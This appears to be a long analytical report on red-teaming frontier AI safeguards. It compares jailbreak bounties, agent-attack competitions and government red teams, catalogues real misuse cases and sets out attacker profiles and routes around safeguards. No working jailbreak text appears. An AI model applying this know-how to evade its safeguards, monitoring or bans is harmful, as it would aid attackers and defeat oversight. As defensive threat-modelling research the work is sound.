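Anthropic reports other limits. Participants could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, although Anthropic's own automated attacker could. Identity checks and the short duration limited the number of private attempts. These limits put participants at a disadvantage compared with a real attacker, but they also had advantages, since they could write the model's standing instructions and had official permission to keep attacking.

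The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic switched to hourly pay to keep participants engaged. A prize gives people little reason to persist when success is unlikely, so a prize alone will attract less effort as safeguards get stronger. A criminal who expects to make millions from an attack has more reason to keep trying. Hourly pay solves part of the problem, though Anthropic does not state the rate.

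### Mass competitions

In a mass competition, many participants attack many models at once. In the largest of these, AISI, Gray Swan and others had the public attack AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, and that more than 60,000 of the attacks, about one in thirty, made an agent break its rules.

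A bounty hunter plays a customer who wants forbidden help, whereas many of the competition's attackers played an outsider who tries to make somebody else's agent act against its owner, for example by revealing private data. The crowd imitates this threat fairly well, because an agent that reads web pages and email will encounter text from thousands of strangers. Most of them will put little effort into attacking it, and a few will be lucky or talented.

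But the figures are of little use for estimating how often a patient specialist with one target would succeed. The success rate averages over all participants, so it mixes beginners with experts and first guesses with refined attacks. A skilled contestant's record over several weeks would be more useful. Contestants also have reason to move to an easier model when one proves difficult, whereas someone who wants a particular company's data can't switch to another company.

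### Government experts

AISI's own red team comes closer to a capable attacker. Its staff specialise in breaking safeguards and have broken those of many models. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

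This roughly fortyfold increase is some of the best evidence that safeguards have improved, but it is based on only two models and one kind of misuse. Seven hours is also less than one long working day, so the change would deter someone with a free evening but not a small group of experts determined to get help with a weapon.

AISI's results for Fable 5 are harder to compare with the rest of this series. In findings that Anthropic quotes, AISI's red teamers needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They were still trying to make it reliably complete a long attack when the model was released.

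AISI warns against comparing these times with its tests of other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The times therefore don't show whether safeguards have become weaker or stronger since the 7-hour result. But AISI partly succeeded against the same safeguards in the same month that Anthropic's bounty came back clean. Bounty participants worked on an imperfect copy with restricted tools, but the difference in expertise probably mattered too.

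One contractor's experience with AISI's automated attack supports this. Trajectory Labs spent its five days looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards by trying to apply the method AISI had announced in February, and made limited progress. The method may not work well on these safeguards, or its inventors may have tacit skill that would have got them further with it.

AISI also tests some safeguards without the time pressure of a release. OpenAI reports that in May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards, including those in GPT-5, as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. Testers can therefore return with new ideas, as a real group of attackers would.

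### What happened after one release

Fable 5 is a rare case where these tests can be compared with later events. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. SecurityWeek reports that soon afterwards someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, which Anthropic disputed. Then a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked this jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

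Calling the earlier tests a failure would be unfair, because Anthropic had written in the system card that it did not expect the classifiers to be perfect, and AISI had already partly bypassed them. The severity of the jailbreak is also open to dispute. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks. According to the Fable 5.1 card, the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. By this standard, Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.

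Still, three weeks of public use led to a jailbreak that the US government took more seriously than anything found through the bounty. The public is much larger than any test team and includes people with motives and methods that no contractor was asked to imitate.

The last item in Anthropic's framework is how easily attackers can find a jailbreak. Attackers with few resources may not have to find one themselves, because they can use a universal jailbreak for free once an expert has published it. A developer concerned only about novices therefore can't rely solely on tests by novices. It also needs to know what experts can find, how likely they are to share it and how quickly the developer can fix the vulnerability.

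### The critics and the developers' reply

Researchers have criticised AI red teaming for neglecting realistic attackers. Sinha and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that it should become a specialised branch of conventional cyber red teaming, which already has methods for emulating an adversary, written rules that hold both sides accountable, and tools that make tests repeatable. Sinha and colleagues also think conventional teams can learn from AI red teams, because AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways and some of their flaws can't be patched.

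Wang and colleagues, in their *Red Teaming Roadmap*, direct their criticism mainly at academic research on getting models to drop their refusals, which they believe has the wrong priorities as a whole. They want red teams to test products against clear safety specifications rather than abstract ethical principles, and to base their attacks on what real attackers might do. They also want tests of the whole deployed system, including how it detects and bans malicious users.

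Current practice addresses part of this criticism. Anthropic's tasks are specific and have clear criteria for success, and its testers attack classifiers as well as the model. But its published accounts of these tests include nothing like the intelligence phase of a bank test. Anthropic seems to choose its testers before it defines the adversary, so the tests simulate an adversary that is convenient to represent.

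The developers' best reply is that a short test doesn't have to reproduce a whole campaign, because testing is only one of their defences. According to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026), Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and instead aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect attackers before they cause harm at scale. OpenAI similarly combines trained refusals and classifiers with later detection and disruption of threats, and treats accounts that seem risky more cautiously. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls this "defense in depth".

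If this works, a real attacker faces a harder problem than a tester. The attacker must find a jailbreak without attracting attention and use it before the developer notices and fixes it. If the developer closes their account, they need another. An outsider may also report the same weakness first to claim a continuing bounty. AISI's rise from minutes to hours suggests that attacks now take more effort, and the repair of Fable 5 within three weeks shows a developer can respond quickly once it knows of a problem.

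This is a good argument against demanding that every test last six months, but it relies on the layers that the tests examine least. A bounty hunter who makes hundreds of attempts with permission doesn't show how soon Anthropic would have banned a stranger for the same behaviour. To measure that, a developer would need testers who use ordinary accounts and are unknown to the staff who monitor for abuse, much as a bank's blue team does not know that the bank is being tested.

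Layers can also fail without anyone noticing, as SecureBio's findings for GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate. The classifiers hid a weakness in the model's refusals, so the system looked as well protected as before. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have met much less resistance than OpenAI expected. Developers can only fix the weaknesses they know about, and although bounty hunters report what they find because they are paid to, a group planning an attack has good reason to keep its findings secret.

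An attacker might also bypass the layers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the version with fewer safeguards. A well-organised group might find it easier to impersonate an approved user or steal their login than to defeat Fable's classifiers, and a jailbreaking contest would not reveal this route.

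### Which attackers the tests cover

The table lists what each programme reported and the attacker it most resembles. The last column is a judgement based on the testers' skill, time and access, not on what the organisers intended.

| Programme | Reported effort | Access and pay | Attacker it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks tried on Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | Launch version of the safeguards; pay not stated | Someone who copies attacks from the internet |
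| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 exchanges per task | Can return to an earlier point after a block | A tireless amateur |
| Constitutional Classifiers bounty, 2025 | Over 3,000 hours, about 16 per person | Prototype; up to $15,000 | Skilled hobbyists with a few free days |
| Gray Swan bounty, 2026 | About 1,000 hours in public, 2,000 private submissions | Mostly a stand-in model; rewards, later some hourly pay | Hobbyists with limited tools |
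| Competition on 22 models | 1.8 million attacks | AI agents with tools | A crowd of opportunists |
| Contractors on Fable 5 and 5.1 | From about 20 hours to about ten days | Fable or a close stand-in; pay not stated | Competent professionals with a week or two |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from first access to final report | Versions with and without safeguards | A user seeking biological help, including one already past the classifiers |
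| Biology teams with Mythos 5.2 | 16 hours | Fewer biological safeguards | Trained specialists with two working days |
| AISI on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Launch version of the safeguards | An expert group in its first week |

Bounties, competitions and lists of known jailbreaks mainly simulate attackers with little money and at most a few days to work. Contractors simulate attackers who are more professional but not much more patient. These tests are useful because such attackers are numerous, and a model that can't stop them is unsafe whether or not a state attacks it.

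AISI's red team and the biology specialists are exceptions, because few attackers could match their skill. SecureBio's tests are another exception, since they show what would happen if an attacker had already beaten some of the safeguards. But each programme only partly simulates a capable attacker. The specialists did not have to break in, and AISI had only a few days before Fable 5's release.

None of the nine comes close to ten specialists working together for six months. Among the bounty rounds, the public week in 2025 involved the most human effort, at 3,700 hours, or about 93 person-weeks. That is roughly a third of the specialists' 260 person-weeks, and it came from 339 separate people. Time matters especially for the long, multi-step attacks that AISI had not yet made reliable after its first two or three days. Another month might have been enough to make them reliable, or the safeguards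 might have held.

Anthropic's published accounts of its cyber tests omit several facts that would help to settle which attackers the results cover: the contractors' rates of pay, the size of each team, its members' experience, and how soon Anthropic's monitoring would have led it to ban a customer who behaved as the testers did. If a ban would have come within a few minutes, 74 hours of permitted attacks could represent months of effort by a real outsider, who would have to keep opening new accounts. An outsider would need only about 74 hours if bans are slow or easy to avoid.

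## Choosing the attacker to test against

A developer has to decide which attacker its testers represent before it hires anyone, because that determines whether 74 hours of testing is enough. "Sophisticated criminals" could mean one experienced hacker or a group of fifty, so the description needs numbers.

### Putting an attacker into numbers

RAND, a US research organisation, has published a five-level scale of attackers that others in AI have borrowed. The levels are called operational capacities (OC). Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the scale in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on preventing the theft of models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply it to the theft of research techniques and know-how.

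| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
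| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including hacking and human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

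Each row describes the most capable attacker at that level, so OC3 covers attackers from slightly more capable than a lone professional up to ten professionals with $1 million. If "several weeks" means four and "several months" means three to six, an OC2 attacker can put in about 4 person-weeks and a ten-person OC3 group can put in 130 to 260. Three contractors working for a week are close to OC2 in labour, and ten specialists working for six months are at the top of OC3. The 36 person-weeks that DORA implies for a bank fall between those two efforts. A developer that claims to have tested against "OC3" should therefore also give the actual numbers.

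A company could not buy a test equivalent to an OC4 operation for the $10 million budgeted at that level. Shared among 100 people for a year, $10 million is $100,000 each, which would barely cover the salaries of good specialists. The figure makes sense only if the state has already paid for much of what the operation uses.

RAND's OC3 category combines two very different attackers, insiders and criminal groups, because defending against them costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. A disgruntled senior researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill, but can already reach sensitive systems. A red team that plays an outside gang tests little of what that researcher could do, so a threat model should list insiders and criminal groups separately.

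RAND designed the scale for theft, so it needs changes to cover misuse of a deployed model. The numbers of people, months and dollars are easy to reuse, but the skills have to be redefined, because ten hackers may know nothing about virology, and a good hacker may be poor at getting a model to drop its refusals. The attacker's starting access also changes, since anyone can open an account.

A level also doesn't predict who will succeed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who judged several routes to a developer's secrets feasible even for an OC1 attacker, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and manipulation of staff. These routes work because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need much skill.

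### The EU's ten professionals

The glossary in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "non-state external threats" as operations by non-state actors comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. These attackers have several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the target. This definition almost exactly matches the outside gang in OC3.

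Developers who sign the Code must write a "Security Goal" stating which threat actors their security should stop. The goal must include these ten professionals, insiders and any other actors the developer expects. The definition of insiders covers AI models that copy themselves out of the company. Signing is voluntary, but the Code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for the models the Code covers from 2 August 2026.

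The Code mentions the ten professionals only in its part on theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. For misuse of a deployed model, it calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, but doesn't specify how many people should apply that pressure, or their time or budget. A developer could therefore defend its weights against ten professionals with several months, test its refusals against two contractors with a week, and describe both as appropriate without contradiction.

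The Code does leave room for a better answer. It lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk, and developers must write scenarios for each serious risk. A careful developer would describe the attacker in those scenarios in numbers. The ten professionals would be a reasonable starting point for cyber misuse, since a criminal gang that could steal a model could also pay to use one. Copying them for biological misuse would be a mistake, because the definition specifies skill in cybersecurity.

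The Code exempts developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. A thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model. Similarly, an attacker who wants to misuse a model has little reason to spend weeks on a jailbreak if a downloadable model offers the same help.

### Attackers in developers' own frameworks

Developers also describe attackers in their safety frameworks, which explain when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Three important ones are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

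| Developer | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree; at a higher threshold, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | No threshold in this policy |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background; at the highest tier, experts | Defined by what the model can do, not by who uses it |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Defined by the added harm, not by who uses the model |

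For biology, all three start with people who lack resources or expertise. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic counts only teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

Anthropic's policy names top-tier states only at a different threshold, where AI can automate the work of large research teams. At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers also guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), a March 2025 update added a threshold about help for "moderately resourced state programs". A May 2025 update excluded all sophisticated insiders from the security standard then in force, which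 had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

These exclusions may be sensible, since no company can defend against everyone, but readers need to know about them. Even if a test against the attackers in the 2025 standard had found no weaknesses, it would not have shown whether the company could stop a skilled insider, and that exclusion appeared only in a footnote.

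The cyber entries are harder for a red team to use. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, includes automating complete cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets". This describes a dangerous ability clearly but doesn't specify the attacker, who could be a teenager or an intelligence service. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers to lowering barriers for "malicious actors", in almost the same words as the EU Code. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework, written to comply with a California law.

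The frameworks mostly describe who would benefit from the model, but that person may not be the one who defeats its safeguards. A novice seeking help with a pathogen might use a jailbreak written by an expert they have never met. OpenAI's term "novice" therefore helps to set up a capability evaluation but does not determine who should test the safeguards.

Anthropic goes further for its higher biological threshold, recommending that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. It recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. It also plans to improve its internal red team until the team is better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. That would be a considerable achievement, but the team would be measured against people who happened to enter a bounty, not against an attacker from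 a threat model.

### Who misuses models today

The frameworks describe the attackers that developers expect. Evidence about actual attackers comes mainly from the developers' own investigations, and there is now a lot of it for cyber misuse.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It recorded which standard hacking techniques each user sought help with and scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

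Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About 69% of the 832 used the model to develop tools, usually malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. These 54 were among the riskiest users, with an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 overall.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. After removing skill from the score, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's skill and the rest of the score, so skill would account for about 8% of the variation. If this holds generally, a developer that tests only against highly skilled hackers could overlook many dangerous users.

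The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If the most skilled users are better at avoiding detection, the sample may understate how much skill matters. Claude also graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who types lazy requests may look like a beginner. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

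The highest-scoring account in the study, at the maximum of 100, belonged to a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users, but its software let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself, while people chose the strategy and controlled the final theft of data.

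Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes another case of a state attacker using AI. A group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine's government and drone industry. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents automatically rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The group could clearly have hacked people without Claude, but used it to save labour and recover faster from detection.

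The same publication describes criminals who appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

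Some misuse, such as distillation, is mainly a commercial threat and has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers, which can be a way to copy abilities cheaply. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. The case is relevant to attackers in general because an organisation that can open thousands of accounts will not give up when it loses one, and it can keep the activity on each account low.

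Other developers report similar trends, though their findings are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that malicious actors use AI to scale up attacks, lower the barriers to entry and make attacks more sophisticated. Google's threat intelligence staff concluded in January 2025 that state-backed groups mainly used its Gemini models to work faster and had not gained new abilities. Anthropic's later cases suggest this conclusion is out of date, at least for groups that can build software around a model.

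There is much less evidence on biology. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found people using its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". The US broadcaster WDBO adds that the people were unnamed and that one request concerned making a virus more harmful. These cases show that the threat is more than hypothetical, but they are too few to show whether a typical attacker is a lone student, an extremist group or a state laboratory.

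### What a developer cannot see

Anthropic's September cases come from users it caught, and it chose cases that were notable or new. A developer has no comparable record of the users it missed. It also can't see what people do with another company's model, or with a downloaded model on their own computers. An attacker who cares about secrecy has good reason to prefer a downloaded model, so the most careful attackers may be the hardest for developers to see.

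Even when a developer can see an account, the person using it may not be its owner. In the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a victim's stolen access key to Anthropic's or another developer's AI for about three weeks, attacking other organisations and building a shop for stolen payment cards. The developer's records would at first have shown this activity as coming from a legitimate business customer. In biology, knowing who the user is may matter even more, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question.

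A developer can also overlook a group of possible attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors' checks were too weak to keep out even a "CB-1" attacker, the lower of its two levels of chemical and biological threat. An attacker at that level who got a contractor job would not have needed a jailbreak.

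Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest public models, the Fable and Mythos class, apart from one case of distillation. The models' safeguards may be working, attackers may have found older models good enough, or some may have used the new ones without being noticed. These explanations have different consequences for a red team, which can't tell from the lack of cases which of them is correct.

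A threat model should therefore include at least the kinds of attackers a developer has already seen misusing its models. A developer that has banned a Russian espionage group can't reasonably exclude states for lack of interest. It also can't conclude that no terrorist group is trying just because it has never seen one. In CBEST, a separate intelligence provider decides which attackers are plausible, so a bank does not have to rely on its own records of past attacks. AI developers could use similar help from governments, other developers and terrorism specialists.

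### The case for weak attackers

There is a reasonable argument for spending most of a testing budget on weak attackers, because there are far more of them and a model adds more to what they can do. A model's advice may make little difference to a state weapons programme that already employs virologists, but more to a graduate with a grudge who has no experts to consult.

A simple calculation shows when the argument works. For any group of attackers, the harm that a model adds is roughly

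added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number who try, p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success without and with the model, and H is the harm from one success. Take 1,000 novices whose chance rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. The model adds 0.9 expected successes. Now take five expert groups whose chance rises from 20% to 25%. The model adds 0.25. The novices are the greater concern unless an expert attack does at least 3.6 times as much harm.

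These numbers are invented and the real ones are very uncertain, but they show what people who disagree about weak attackers would need to discuss. The argument is strong if novices are numerous and their attacks would be about as deadly as an expert's. It is weak if experts could cause a pandemic while novices would at worst poison a few people, because a small rise in the experts' chance of success could then outweigh everything else.

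The cyber evidence also qualifies the claim that states don't need a model. The Russian group didn't need Claude to hack, but used it anyway because states value speed and labour too. A developer should ask whether an attacker gains from the model, not just whether the attacker depends on it.

Another objection is that weak and strong attackers trade with each other. Anthropic notes that criminals who break into networks often resell the access, so a buyer can start from a position they could never have reached alone. Anyone can also download software for running AI-driven attacks that reproduces much of what the attackers in the November 2025 espionage campaign had to build. Weaker attackers can also sell to stronger ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the computing power to use a stolen research technique could sell the technique to someone with enough.

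Jailbreaks spread especially easily, since a novice can copy one that an expert has published. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that highly effective universal jailbreaks were the most concerning, and it assessed those already public in a separate section of its February 2026 risk report. Under the severity framework that Anthropic drafted for Fable 5, a jailbreak gets the lowest discoverability score if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person keeps it confidential, and the highest once somebody posts it online.

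The same framework separates skill with AI from skill in hacking. A jailbreak might be easy for anyone to use yet give answers that only an expert could turn into an attack, or it might be hard to use yet give answers that a novice could turn into one. A published jailbreak therefore removes only one obstacle for a novice, who may still lack a laboratory or the judgement to spot a wrong answer. The danger also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working, because developers can block it.

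AI is also reducing the skill that attacks require. Anthropic claims in its September publication that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys who sustained a campaign against several victims. Anthropic judges that this would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. The company has some interest in presenting its models as powerful, but a stronger interest in not advertising that criminals use them, and the low correlation between skill and risk also supports its claim. A red team's description of an attacker as "one person with limited expertise" therefore goes out of date quickly, because the tools available to that person keep improving.

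The argument for testing against weak attackers is therefore largely right about who benefits from a model, especially in biology, but wrong about who should search for the jailbreak. A threat model should distinguish the user, who wants to cause harm and needs the model's help, from the finder, who works out how to get past the safeguards. Sometimes one person does both. When they are different people, a test of the safeguards should imitate the finder, and a capability evaluation should imitate the user.

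### A way to choose

A developer can turn this into a procedure with six steps.

1. Name the harm and the route to it. "Misuse" is too broad. "Getting past the safeguards of our public model to plan the release of a known pathogen" is specific enough to suggest who might try.
2. List everyone who might plausibly take that route. Start with observed cases, then add actors whom the developer could not have seen. Cost should not matter yet, because removing attackers who are expensive to imitate would lead straight back to a convenient adversary.
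3. Describe each attacker in numbers. Give the people, time, money, starting access and number of attempts, with separate entries for skill with AI and skill in the harmful field.
4. Estimate what the model adds for each one. Compare it with the help they could get from search engines, downloadable models and their own colleagues.
5. Ask who could supply them. If a stronger group might sell or publish a jailbreak, describe that group as the finder and the weaker one as the user.
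6. Choose the attackers to imitate, and write down the ones left out with the reason for each. "Gains nothing from the model" and "we cannot afford to imitate them" are both honest reasons, but only the first suggests that the attacker is harmless.

Testing against one attacker can sometimes cover several. If a group matches or exceeds a lone hacker in every respect, a test that faithfully imitates the group also covers the lone hacker. This fails if the group lacks something the weaker attacker has, such as an employee's login. Expert testers can also overlook crude methods that amateurs would try, so a quick check of known jailbreaks is still worthwhile.

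The choice of attacker needs regular review. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to set out the steps of an attack in order and to update their threat models as models improve and criminals find new uses for them. Obvious occasions for a review include a new model, a published jailbreak, and a misuse case involving someone who was not on the list of attackers.

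### A biological threat

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help people with a basic technical background produce a known pathogen. The developer could test against a lone graduate researcher, a small extremist group, a well-resourced group with recent PhDs, or a state programme.

The small group is a good choice of user to test against. It might consist of three people with science degrees who have a few months and $50,000. Nearly all the plots in Zhang's European analysis cost about that much or less. The three have ordinary accounts and no particular talent for jailbreaking. The lone researcher has less money and help but may know more microbiology than any of them, so the developer should give one member of the group the same training to cover the researcher too.

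The finder should be much stronger. A plausible profile is two or three specialists in breaking safeguards who work on the model for two months and publish what they find for recognition. They have no interest in weapons. Their work would total roughly 17 to 26 person-weeks, which is several times the labour of an OC2 attacker and far more than that of the contractors who tested Fable 5. The two-month figure is a judgement, and a developer that repairs published jailbreaks within days could justify assuming a shorter period than one that takes weeks.

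The well-resourced group gains less from help with a known pathogen, since its PhDs could do much of the work themselves. That changes if the model might also help create a new pathogen. A group with millions of dollars could hire its own people to find a jailbreak and keep it secret, so the developer would not receive a report and fix it. The developer should then also test against a single group of about ten people who combine biological and jailbreaking skills.

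The developer might omit the remaining attacker, the state programme, because such a programme has its own specialists and could run a downloadable model in private. This reason is defensible for a known pathogen, but it gets weaker as the developer's model approaches the ability of the best specialists, who are scarce even for states.

### A cyber threat

Now suppose the model is very good at hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest tier in its framework. The candidate attackers for a model like this include hobbyists, extortion gangs and state espionage groups. Some skilled criminals and states have recently used much weaker models.

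An extortion gang is the natural first choice. The developer could borrow the EU Code's figures of ten professionals, several months and up to €1 million, but would need to change the rest of the profile to fit misuse. The gang has dozens of accounts, some under stolen identities, and replaces any that the developer bans. It also has access keys stolen from real businesses and uses other AI models for steps that the developer's model refuses. Unlike the biological group, it can find its own jailbreaks, because it has the money to search for them and a commercial reason to keep a working one secret.

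Testing against this gang would cover most hobbyists but would not fully cover a state group, which might have ten times as many people and could wait a year for a good opportunity. With a weaker model, the developer might reasonably stop at the gang, because a state would gain only some speed. If the model can find serious flaws that few human experts could, a state gains much more, and the Russian case shows that states will bother with a commercial product. The developer should then add an OC4 attacker to its list. Gekker and colleagues doubt that any commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states, so the developer may have to ask a government for help or record that this attacker remains untested.

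## Setting the scope and the testers' starting access

A developer that has chosen to imitate an extortion gang of ten professionals with €1 million must also tell its testers what to attack, how they may reach it and what would count as success. In threat-led testing, a scenario is a written description of these three things for one attacker.

### Turning an attacker into scenarios

DORA's rules for banks offer a model for choosing attack scenarios. Under the European Commission's regulation, the intelligence provider proposes scenarios with different threat actors and methods, aimed at every critical function in the scope. The head of the bank's control team selects at least three. At most one may be based on a possible future threat instead of intelligence about existing ones. Without this limit, a bank could fill its test with hypothetical attackers that suit its testers.

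At least one scenario must involve the loss of a service, one the corruption of data and one the exposure of confidential information. For each scenario, the testers' plan names the simulated attacker, the attacker's motives, the target systems, the expected route and the flags. The Bank of England also asks for success criteria at every step, which reduces disputes afterwards.

For an AI developer, exposure of confidential information would include theft of the model's weights, and corruption would include secret changes to the model or its safeguards. Misuse fits none of the three banking categories, because a jailbroken model can help a criminal write malware while it stays online and unaltered, with its weights safe. A developer needs misuse as a fourth category, or it would miss the threat that refusals and classifiers are meant to stop.

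For the model in the last section that is very good at hacking, a minimum set of misuse scenarios might look like this:

| Attacker | Target | Route | Measurable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion gang of ten | The public model's hacking ability | Dozens of accounts and a business customer's stolen access key | The model completes an agreed attack on a replica network before the developer closes every account |
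| Disgruntled contractor at a supplier | A version of the model with fewer safeguards | The contractor's own login | The contractor uses that version for an agreed forbidden task for a week without anyone stepping in |
| Small group with hundreds of AI agents (forward-looking) | The public model's safeguards | Automated requests around the clock | The agents find a universal jailbreak within an agreed budget |

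The gang scenario draws on what Anthropic has seen criminals do with stolen access keys. The contractor scenario draws on the eleven months when Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' platforms. This scenario has less support, because the lapse shows that a weakness existed but not that an attacker used it. All three goals are specific enough to check. With a vague goal like "misuse the model for hacking", the testers and the developer could disagree about whether the testers had succeeded, however many borderline answers the model gave.

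One of DORA's criteria for selecting scenarios could still favor adversaries that are convenient to imitate. The head of the control team must consider whether the testers think a scenario is feasible, and testers may judge the attacks they already know to be the most feasible. The authority can object, because it must approve the intelligence report containing the scenarios. A developer without such an authority should at least record every scenario it dropped as infeasible.

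### Which routes to include

The table lists nine ways a capable attacker can reach a frontier model, or a good substitute for it, and the access testers would need for each. The last column describes the attacker the testers would actually represent if the developer left that route out of the test.

| Route | What testers would start with | Attacker if the developer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | An ordinary account | Someone who overlooks the simplest way in |
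| API, a connection that lets software send requests | An access key and a budget | Someone who types every request by hand |
| Agent products | An account with tools, such as a web browser | Someone who wants advice but does all the work alone |
| Cloud resellers | An account with each company that sells the model | Someone who buys only from the developer |
| Many accounts at once | Dozens of accounts with no visible connection | Someone who gives up after one ban |
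| Stolen business accounts | A key lent by a customer who agrees to the test | Someone who never steals |
| Insiders | A staff login and laptop | Someone who has no help inside the company |
| Suppliers | A contractor's login | Someone who attacks only the developer itself |
| Downloadable weights | The weights, and computers to retrain them | Someone who can't run a model privately |

Such a change is easy to miss because the written threat model stays the same. A developer can still report that it tested against a gang of ten with €1 million, even though its testers acted as a gang that never steals or opens a second account.

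Leaving out a route can only make the developer look safer. If an attacker can choose between *n* routes, with costs c₁ to cₙ, the attacker has to pay only for the cheapest:

cost of success = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

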